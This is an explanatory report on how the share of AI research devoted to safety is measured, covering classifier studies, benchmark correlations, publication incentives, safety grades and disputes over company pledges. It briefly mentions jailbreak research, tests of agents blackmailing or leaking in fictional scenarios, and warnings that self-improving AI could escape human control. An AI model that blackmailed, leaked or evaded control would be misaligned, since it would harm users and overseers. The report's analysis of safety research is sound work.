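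They also argued that without reliable ways to make AI safe, a careful developer has to choose between releasing an unsafe system and falling behind rivals who accept more risk. Better safety research, they said, would make that choice less stark, and governments might not need extreme measures to stop companies from cutting corners.

The paper doesn't derive the figure of one third. It calls this amount comparable to funding for capabilities, but if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much. The two would be equal only if a third of the budget went to something else, such as adapting models for particular products.

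The proposal defines safety research broadly, including reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, as well as interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's 6% therefore can't show how far the company is from the target, because it is a share of computing and leaves out any work that also improves capabilities.

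How work that serves both safety and capabilities is counted could decide whether a company complies. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on work that only improves safety, 30% on work that serves both purposes and 60% on capabilities alone, its safety share is 10% under Dean and Larsen's rule and 40% if everything that helps safety counts. The company falls well short of the target under the first definition and comfortably meets it under the second. A legal minimum would need a much more precise definition than a call to action does, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for the broader one.

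Increasing safety funding may also bring diminishing returns. Raising safety from 6% of a budget to a third would increase its funding more than fivefold even if the budget didn't grow. If the number of safety researchers kept growing at 21% a year, it would take about nine years to increase as much. Companies could move capabilities researchers to safety much faster, but the extra projects might be less useful than the existing ones. In Gan's model, adding dedicated computing for safety achieves relatively little if much of the progress on safety would happen without it.

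Capabilities research has diminishing returns too, which weakens this objection. Gan assumes that the speed of capabilities research grows with the square root of its computing, so halving the computing slows it by about 29%. If safety received a third of the research computing at Gan's hypothetical company, its share of the company's total would rise from 5% to 18.3%, while the share for capabilities would fall from 50% to 36.7%. Safety research would have 3.7 times as much computing, and capabilities research would be about 14% slower at any given date and level of AI ability.

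## Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the safety share for a whole set of publications run from about 3% to 16%:

| Study | What counts as safety | Corpus | Total | Labelling | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | Scholarly articles in English | 1.84 million | Trained classifier | 2019–2024 | 3.1% |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Frontier safety | Three conferences | 55,794 | Language model | 2019–2026 | 4.2% |
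| Silva and Oduro | Frontier safety as a main aim | Ten conferences | 69,290 | Language model, two passes | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Broad, but without ethics | Twelve venues | 102,329 | Keywords, then a language model | 2020–2025 | 2.8% |
| Stanford HAI | Security and safety keywords | Three conferences | 12,249 | Keywords, then checks | 2025 | 3.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | Very broad, with testing, ethics and policy | Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | Keywords, then a language model | 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |
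| Strauss and colleagues, companies | The same | Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | The same | 2020 to March 2025 | 16% |

The shares for ETO and Stanford HAI are estimates from their published counts. The table leaves out *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which has a curve for each company instead of a single share.

Differences in dates explain more of the disagreement than they seem to. The tracker's 8.3% for 2026 is about four times the 2% usually quoted from ETO. But ETO's newest data cover 2019 to 2024, and in those years only 585 of the tracker's 31,566 papers (1.9%) were classed as safety papers. So in that period safety work made up a smaller share of papers at the three conferences than of scholarly articles as a whole, probably because the tracker's definition is much narrower.

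### Six borderline papers

Four of the studies include rules detailed enough to apply to borderline cases. This table shows whether each kind of paper would count as safety under each study's rules. "Private learning" means training a model without exposing the personal data it learns from.

| Paper | ETO | Strauss and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot on human feedback | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes, if safety is a main aim |
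| Interpretability on a toy model | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial examples for image models | Yes | Yes, but rarely in the corpus | Probably | No (reliability) |
| Jailbreaks of chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness in lending | Yes | Yes, but rarely in the corpus | No (ethics) | No (ethics) |
| Private learning | Usually not | Yes | No (ethics) | No (ethics) |

Only the jailbreak paper clearly counts under all four rubrics. Strauss and colleagues' definition would admit all six papers, but their corpus contains only generative AI research, so a paper on lending could be included only if it involved something like a language model.

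Research can meet a narrow definition of safety work without meeting a broad one. Silva and Oduro count interpretability research on a toy model, but ETO might not, because its definition refers to real-world use and toy models are never deployed. So no single conversion factor can turn a broad count into a narrow one.

ETO counts a paper on preventing discrimination in lending as safety research. It assumes that people who design credit-scoring systems don't intend them to discriminate illegally, so preventing discrimination is part of making the system work as intended. Under the other two rubrics that separate safety from ethics, the same paper counts as ethics because of who would be harmed.

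The published topic counts from Silva and Oduro show how much a single rule can matter:

| Change to their rubric | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| Leave out alignment training | 1,784 | 2.6% |
| No change | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Add research on privacy | 3,131 | 4.5% |
| Add research on fairness and discrimination | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| Add all ethics research | 6,408 | 9.2% |

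The largest share in the table is more than four times the smallest, even though every share is based on the same papers, total and classifier.

### Why training on human feedback is the hardest case

All four rubrics count at least some research on training chatbots with human feedback, but this is also where safety is hardest to separate from capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether benchmarks for AI safety measure anything different from general ability. Their method had three steps:

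1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score. This is a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured about 71%.
3. They compared the models' order on the capabilities score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. A value of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

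The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hardly distinct from a test of ability. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In these examples from their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
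| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*.

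Human-preference benchmarks track ability because people prefer a more capable assistant. MT-Bench, for instance, uses a language model to grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, and the grading is designed to match people's preferences. Some of the best base models, which have had no chat training, did better on it than many chat models. If a paper reports that human feedback raised a model's MT-Bench score, more computing might have produced the same improvement, so a reader can't tell from that result alone whether the paper is about safety.

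A classifier has to rely on how authors describe their work, and "alignment" can describe either safety or capabilities research. People who compile lists by hand can also be influenced by who wrote a paper. Ren and colleagues argue that research from safety teams and well-known safety researchers is often labeled safety by default, even when it is close to ordinary capabilities research.

Whether alignment training counts as safety work affects company counts the most. Alignment training makes up 18% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found and 20% of the tracker's. Human feedback makes up 39% of the company list that Delaney and colleagues made. That category includes work on supervising very capable systems, and scores on the benchmarks for this work also closely track ability.

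Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that can be measured separately from general capabilities. This definition would change the classification of some of the six borderline papers. Jailbreak research and much bias research would count as safety work. Whether research on image models counted would depend on the kind of failure it studied, because resistance to deliberately altered images had a −41.8% correlation with capabilities, while accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation.

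Silva and Oduro cite *Safetywashing* as a reason for putting reliability in its own category. But their rules exclude attacks on image models, even though the correlations in *Safetywashing* suggest these are separate from ability. The rules also include alignment training, even though its usual benchmarks correlate with ability.

The proposed definition would be hard to use for counting papers, though. Ren and colleagues compared different models, but a paper on training methods often compares two versions of the same model. It could show a real gain in safety at the same level of ability, even on a benchmark where scores rise with ability across models. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, the largest topic in both conference studies, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

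### What researchers have argued since

Readers questioned the method in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues' forum post summarising their findings. One pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, so they may also have had more safety training. The correlation between capability and safety scores would then reflect the history of AI development more than what the benchmark measures. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by picking models with extra safety training.

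One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models and tests are used and don't show cause and effect, but still considered them a practical starting point for finding safety problems that larger models won't solve. According to the post itself, TruthfulQA scores had tracked ability less closely among weaker models.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 that can act as agents, and measured their ability with two knowledge tests. More knowledgeable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34.

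Wang and colleagues didn't test the earlier finding about human preferences, so their results don't contradict it, but they show how unstable such correlations can be. On one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The correlation between recognising safe records and general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for 20. When the score gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the correlation for the same 20 models was 0.71. Someone applying a rubric that excludes any benchmark correlated with ability could therefore include or exclude this one, depending on how it was scored.

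*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than gains in general ability would predict. This is a good reason not to exclude alignment training altogether. A sensible compromise would be to count papers that test for harmful behaviour and leave out those that report only preference scores, although abstracts may not always give enough detail to tell the two apart.

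### How central safety has to be

Two studies with the same definition can still disagree about papers that mention safety as a secondary benefit. Silva and Oduro's centrality test removed 31% of their safety papers, reducing the count from 3,172 to 2,182, but only 19% of their ethics papers. Authors may be more inclined to mention safety in passing than ethics, or the first pass may have been more lenient about safety.

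ETO counts a paper only if safety is its main subject, while the tracker has no such threshold. Cutting the tracker's 2025 share by the same 31% would lower it from 6.1% to 4.2%. That correction is probably too large, because the tracker's model seems to have been stricter to begin with. Silva and Oduro's share for 2025 was about 8% before they applied their centrality test, compared with the tracker's 6.1%.

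Keyword searches set almost no threshold for what counts as safety work. If Strauss and colleagues had stopped after their keyword search, they would have put the overall safety share at around 50% instead of 12.5%.

### What the total includes

One study can find more safety papers than another and still report a lower share. ETO lists 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon, 452 from MIT and 445 from Stanford, a total of 1,543. Strauss and colleagues found 795 across those three universities and three others. They nevertheless put the university safety share at 12%, while ETO's data give 4.5% for the United States as a whole. The comparison is rough because ETO counts a joint article once for each university and the years differ slightly, but the gap in the counts is large.

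The measurements disagree mainly because Strauss and colleagues measure safety's share of generative AI papers rather than of all AI papers. Suppose a university has published 1,000 AI papers and 60 of them are on safety, a share of 6%. If 300 of the 1,000 papers are about generative AI, and 40 of those 300 are on safety, the share among generative AI papers is about 13%. The share is higher because counting only generative AI papers removes 70% of all the papers but only a third of the safety papers.

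Looking only at leading conferences also raises the share, once the definitions are similar. From 2020 to 2024, Silva and Oduro found 900 safety papers and 3,013 ethics papers out of 49,130. Roughly 40% of the ethics papers were about fairness and discrimination, most of which ETO would count as safety. Adding these gives

(900 + 1,200) ÷ 49,130 ≈ 4.3%,

compared with 3.1% for all scholarly articles from 2019 to 2024. The gap would be larger if the 4.3% also included research on robustness and explainability that Silva and Oduro put in their reliability class. The gap exists partly because the conferences publish much less applied work.

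### Correcting for classifier errors

Even with an agreed definition and total, classifiers make mistakes. Precision is an awkward measure for correcting them because it depends on how common safety papers are. The *false-positive rate*, the fraction of non-safety papers that a classifier wrongly labels as safety, does not have this problem. If *p* is the true safety share, then

observed share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate.

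Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, so the true share is 2%. A classifier with 80% recall finds 160 of them. If its false-positive rate is only 2%, it also wrongly labels 196 of the other 9,800. It therefore labels 356 papers as safety, an observed share of 3.56%, which is nearly double the true share. Its precision is 160 ÷ 356, or 45%.

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*p* = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

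In the example, this is (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2%, as it should be.

The correction works only if the error rates come from papers like those in the corpus. ETO's published test results imply a false-positive rate of about 12.6%, if 30% of the test articles were about safety. At that rate, the classifier would have labelled at least 12.6% of all AI articles as safety, but it labelled only about 3.1%, so the formula gives a negative share. The test articles, many of them from safety-related venues, must have been unusually hard to classify.

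The false-positive rate across all AI articles can't be much more than 3%, but nobody has measured it. If recall is 79.8%, as in the test, the true share under ETO's definition could vary considerably:

| False-positive rate | True safety share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 1.4% |

Roytburg and Miller had a similar problem with their keyword search. In a test on 225 papers, it found 90.7% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. If 3% of papers were about safety, a search with those rates would match 43% of all papers, and only 6% of the matches would be safety papers. But their safety and ethics keywords together matched 13% of NeurIPS papers, so the false-positive rate there must have been far lower. This may be because the test counted ethics papers that matched safety keywords as errors.

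A language model then filtered the results to remove false hits. If a second filter like this wrongly keeps 5% of the irrelevant papers that reach it, a false-positive rate of 41.3% falls to 2.1%. It can't raise recall, because it only removes papers.

In the conference studies, the choice of language model seems to matter less than the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro estimated that their first pass would have kept 12.5% of all papers as safety or ethics with Gemma, compared with 12.1% with the model they chose. Adding privacy research to their definition of safety would change the count by 43%.

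### Two conference studies with the same answer

For 2020 to 2025, the tracker has 1,320 safety papers out of 41,114, or 3.2%. Silva and Oduro found 3.1%. But the two studies are not very independent, since they cover many of the same papers and both used DeepSeek models.

The tracker's definitions are also so similar to Silva and Oduro's that one set was probably taken from the other, or both came from the same source. The tracker's safety class is named "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", and Silva and Oduro's is "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". Both have a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. All 17 of the tracker's safety subdomains appear among Silva and Oduro's 19, including unusual choices such as AI welfare and biorisk. The two studies' agreement therefore shows that the method gives repeatable results, but it is weak evidence that the definition is a good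 one or that the labels are correct.

The two studies divide safety papers into topics differently. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up about 25% of the safety papers in both, but adversarial robustness alone is 13% in the tracker and 6% in Silva and Oduro's study. The studies cover different years and venues, which may explain some of the difference, but the boundary between the two topics is probably also unclear.

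Roytburg and Miller's 2.8% is more independent, since they used a Gemini model and wrote a different definition. But it doesn't much support the other two figures, because the papers they counted as safety were mostly different ones.

A better check would be to have several people label a random sample without seeing any model's answers. If they read 1,000 of the conference papers and found 31 about safety, the 95% confidence interval for the safety share would be about 2.2% to 4.4%, which is narrow enough to detect a large error in the 3% estimate. If people with different views of AI safety labeled the same papers, their labels would also show how much of the remaining disagreement is about the definition.

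## What a company's published share shows about its priorities

If a company says publicly that it puts safety first, people expect much of its published research to be about safety. If that share falls, they tend to conclude that the company's priorities have changed. Finke drew roughly this conclusion about Anthropic, but he also warned that the connection between his data and what he wanted to know was doubtful.

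All three leading companies describe safety as central to their work. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company rests on the principle that AI "should be a force for human progress, not peril" (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). OpenAI lists "human control" among the principles that guide its safety work, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers say their priority is making sure "AGI goes well", according to the Future of Life Institute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*.

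None of these statements includes a promise that safety will make up a particular share of research, so a low share can't directly contradict them. OpenAI's 2023 pledge did include a number, but it was for computing power, which measures effort rather than publications.

### How publication rates change the share

A company's published papers don't reliably show its priorities if it publishes safety research more readily than its other work. Companies have good reason to do this, because a better way to train a model is worth a lot of money to competitors, while a paper on interpretability gives away little and improves the company's reputation. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* made this objection to Finke's figures, and one added that many companies are still good about publishing safety work with commercial uses.

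A short formula shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the effort share, measured here as the fraction of a company's research projects that are about safety. Let *a* be the fraction of its safety projects that it publishes, and *b* the fraction of its other projects that it publishes. Then

published share = *sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

Suppose a company has 1,000 projects of equal size, and 10% of them are about safety. It publishes 50% of the safety projects and 5% of the others, which gives 50 safety papers and 45 other papers. The published share is then 50 ÷ 95, or about 53%. Someone who saw only the papers would think the company worked mainly on safety, even though 90% of its projects were about something else.

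Changing *b* alone can produce almost any result:

| Other projects published (*b*) | Safety papers | Other papers | Published safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 20% | 50 | 180 | 22% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 2% | 50 | 18 | 74% |

Judged by its published share, a company would seem to care more about safety if it became more secretive about its products, and less if its product teams began to write more blog posts. The latter is Finke's more charitable explanation for Anthropic's decline.

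The published share can move in the opposite direction from the effort share. If the company in the example raised its effort share from 10% to 15% while *b* rose from 5% to 10%, it would publish 75 safety papers and 85 others. Its published share would fall from 53% to 47%, even though it was doing 50% more safety research.

Dividing safety papers by other papers, instead of by all papers, makes the formula simpler:

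safety papers ÷ other papers = (*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) × (*a* ÷ *b*).

To calculate the share of a company's research effort that goes to safety from its published share, one needs to know only how readily it publishes safety work relative to other work. Safety makes up very roughly 14% of Google DeepMind's publications from 2023 to 2025. If DeepMind publishes safety work three times as readily as other work, its effort share is about 5%. If it publishes safety work half as readily, its effort share is about 25%.

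Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. By the same formula, a company that devotes 6% of its effort to safety would have to publish safety projects about 16 times as readily as its other projects for safety to make up half of its published research. Anthropic could need a lower ratio, because safety projects tend to use less computing and so probably make up more than 6% of its projects.

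### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can rarely observe *a* or *b*, but there is some evidence that companies have become less willing to publish research on their main products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

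A six-month embargo delays papers but doesn't by itself stop them, so its effect on the safety share should be temporary. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others a year, and from January it delays all the others by six months. Only 40 of the others would come out in the first year, which would raise the safety share from 20% to 33%. The next year the share would go back to 20%. Finke's data for DeepMind end in 2025, so the embargo may account for part of the slight rise he found. The effect was probably small, because much of DeepMind's research is on science and other applications, which the embargo on generative AI papers wouldn't cover.

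Restricting publication may make it harder for a company to attract and keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind became worse at attracting and keeping staff around the time it tightened its publication rules, and that a quarter of those who left over the previous year went to Anthropic. Researchers at Zeki, who compiled the figures, think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who want to do research. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules caused the change. But if scientists do value the chance to publish, a company can offer it through safety papers while giving up fairly little.

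Secrecy is common among AI start-ups too. John Ioannidis, who studies how science works at Stanford, and his colleagues looked for publications by all 317 AI "unicorns" that existed between 1998 and 2025. These are private companies valued at more than $1 billion. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes the results:

- The researchers counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. They found 2,077, of which 688 were preprints.
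- More than half of the companies had none.
- The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%.
- OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had published five or more qualifying papers.

Together, the companies produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025, according to a news report reprinted by the blog Roughly Daily. Ioannidis called the absence of scientific documentation a "very weird paradox" for a field that is supposedly reshaping science.

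Other researchers were less surprised. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the transformer as an example, since Google patented parts of it but nobody pays Google to use it.

The study supports the claim that AI companies leave most of their research out of the scientific literature, but it doesn't show that they publish safety work more readily, because it didn't separate safety from other subjects. It also left out blog posts and technical reports, which make up much of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about safety. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that many start-ups prefer these formats because peer review is too slow.

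If a few people write most of a company's papers, as the finding about OpenAI's eight authors suggests, the published share partly reflects what those people happen to work on. The share could fall sharply if two or three prolific safety researchers left, even if hundreds of others carried on as before.

### Safety findings that stay unpublished

Companies also have reasons not to publish safety research, and Delaney and colleagues list several in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Publishing could help attackers. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors or foreign governments. And sometimes nobody wants to spend the time to write a paper.

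A good reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, which gives it a reason to publish safety research, but a paper on the flaws of its own product could harm that reputation. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

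A company's published share can understate its safety research as well as overstate it. For example, if a company publishes 20% of its safety projects and 40% of its other projects, safety work that takes up 10% of its research effort will make up only about 5% of its publications.

The publication rate also differs between topics. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some work on robustness. If a company had 50 projects on each topic and published 80% of the interpretability projects but only 20% of the robustness projects, interpretability would make up 80% of its papers on the two topics despite receiving half of the effort. This could partly explain why interpretability has a large share in counts of company papers.

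Companies probably publish safety research more readily than research on how to train their best language models, because sharing the latter would do them much more commercial harm. That may not be true of all their other research. DeepMind has little reason to hide a paper on weather or proteins, so it could publish a much larger fraction of its non-safety research than OpenAI does, even if both companies were equally secretive about their chatbots. If both then put the same share of their effort into safety and published the same fraction of that work, safety would make up a smaller share of DeepMind's publications.

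### What published research can still show

Research that a company keeps secret may make its own products safer, but others can't use or check it. The Future of Life Institute values publication itself because it allows outside scrutiny and helps other researchers understand the problems. Publication matters most for dangers that any developer could cause. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception and tells nobody, the public remains exposed to deception by other companies' models.

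For other researchers, the number and quality of a company's safety papers matter more than their share. A company that publishes 100 good safety papers out of 1,000 gives them more to work with than one that publishes ten out of 20. Ghosh would judge companies by whether they release enough code, data or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) for others to verify the results and build on them. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that both open and secret AI research could speed up the development of models that cause serious harm.

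The published share is also more useful for following one company over time than for ranking several. Imagine two companies that both devote 10% of their projects to safety. The first publishes safety work ten times as readily as other work, and the second only twice as readily:

| | Published share at 10% effort | Published share at 20% effort |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 53% | 71% |
| Second company | 18% | 33% |

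Ranking the companies by published share would wrongly put the first company far ahead. But if both doubled their effort share, both published shares would rise, so each company's trend would still show the direction of the change. This holds only while the ratio between the publication rates stays about the same, and DeepMind's 2025 rules may well have changed that ratio.

A company's safety share can rise because it publishes less of other kinds of research, so it helps to look at the number of safety papers too. The number of DeepMind papers on the Future of Life Institute's list fell between 2023 and 2025, while Finke's estimate of DeepMind's safety share rose slightly. We would expect both changes if DeepMind had cut its other publications by a larger proportion. However, the fall could easily be chance, and the two sources define safety differently.

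Any effort share rests on the assumption that the work is useful enough for more of it to be better. One reader of Finke's post argued that the share hardly mattered because none of the companies' safety work could prevent AI from killing everyone. Most safety researchers would presumably disagree.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

Because papers are limited evidence, evaluators also look at what companies test, disclose and promise. The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition appeared in July. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a grade from A to F in each of six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The Future of Life Institute then averaged the grades into a score, counting an A as 4.0.

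In this table, the "existential safety" area covers preparation for extreme risks, including technical safety research. The last column is the institute's count of safety publications.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 40 |
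| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0 |

The companies with the most publications have the highest grades, but grades don't closely follow publication counts. OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind, both overall and on existential safety, with 12 fewer publications. Z.ai had none but scored about the same as Alibaba. Publications are one of many indicators, and the experts considered OpenAI the best of the nine companies at risk assessment in practice, partly because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers.

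Even the leading companies did badly on existential safety. The institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping very capable AI under control, although all three regularly update their research plans on the subject. A company can evidently publish dozens of safety papers without convincing reviewers that it is prepared to control such AI.

Selective disclosure also affects the index, which relies mostly on public information. The institute can't verify official reports, so it has to assume they are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. A company that does careful work in secret would get a worse grade than it deserves. The index therefore partly measures openness, and its grades also depend on the judgement of the particular experts who gave them.

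### Safety tests for each model

Counting safety tests per released model avoids one weakness of the published share. A company can reduce its total number of papers by keeping research secret, but it can't hide the models it has released.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, made such a count for nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the results for models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026:

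| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 857 | 100% |
| Safety result that matched a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result that the firm could match to the model. The figure for results at launch is especially useful because a test published months later can't help anyone decide whether to start using a model.

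These numbers show only how rarely the companies disclosed results, since they could have tested models privately. The count also gives every release the same weight. A developer that released one powerful model and nine minor variants, and published results only for the powerful one, would score 10% despite having covered the most important case. A weighted count would show whether this happened often. Published results can also be uninformative, because some safety benchmarks mostly track general ability.

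As more governments require disclosure, these counts will also become weaker evidence of what companies choose to do. California and New York, for instance, now have laws on safety frameworks for developers of advanced AI, so a company could publish a framework only to comply.

### Promises to stop

Decisions that cost a company money or slow it down are better evidence of its priorities than papers, which are cheap by comparison. Several companies once promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute traced how these promises changed:

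| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | No such commitment |
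| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" risk threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" |

Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

A count of Anthropic's papers wouldn't have revealed that the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. It did so in early 2026, just after its yearly number of safety publications had nearly tripled in two years.

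Anthropic says the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so strict limits on one company could be counterproductive if its competitors ignored them. The argument is coherent, since a pause by one careful company might just let a less careful one take the lead. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Outsiders also can't easily tell a company that has sincerely reconsidered from one that never intended to keep a demanding promise.

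Other decisions suggest the opposite. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Yet the reviewers who ranked Anthropic first also criticised some of its other military work, so a company's conduct doesn't clearly show its priorities either.

### The dispute over Anthropic

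On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and a large group of public figures accused the company of misleading people about its priorities. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

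They included people who rarely agree about AI, such as Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. The center made three main charges, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported:

- Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, but presents its work on them to investors as an advantage.
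- It weakened its safety policy in February by dropping the unilateral promise to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken bills on AI safety.

None of these charges depends on how much safety research Anthropic publishes. Even if all its papers were about safety, the signatories could still object to its race to build self-improving AI. They might object more, since they accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, and safety papers help a company earn a reputation for safety. A company that benefits from looking safe has an extra reason to publish its safety research, so its published share is a less reliable measure of the effort it puts into safety.

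Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The signatories later accused it of weakening that policy. Both sides argued about safeguards and decisions, not about the share of research devoted to safety.

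The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't settle the dispute either. In July it ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, though the highest grade was a C+. Four months later, both Tegmark and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement. Signing it is compatible with the ranking, because the safest of the nine companies can still be unsafe.

After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Raising the safety share of the company's publications from 30% to 60% would not show whether it had found a plan.
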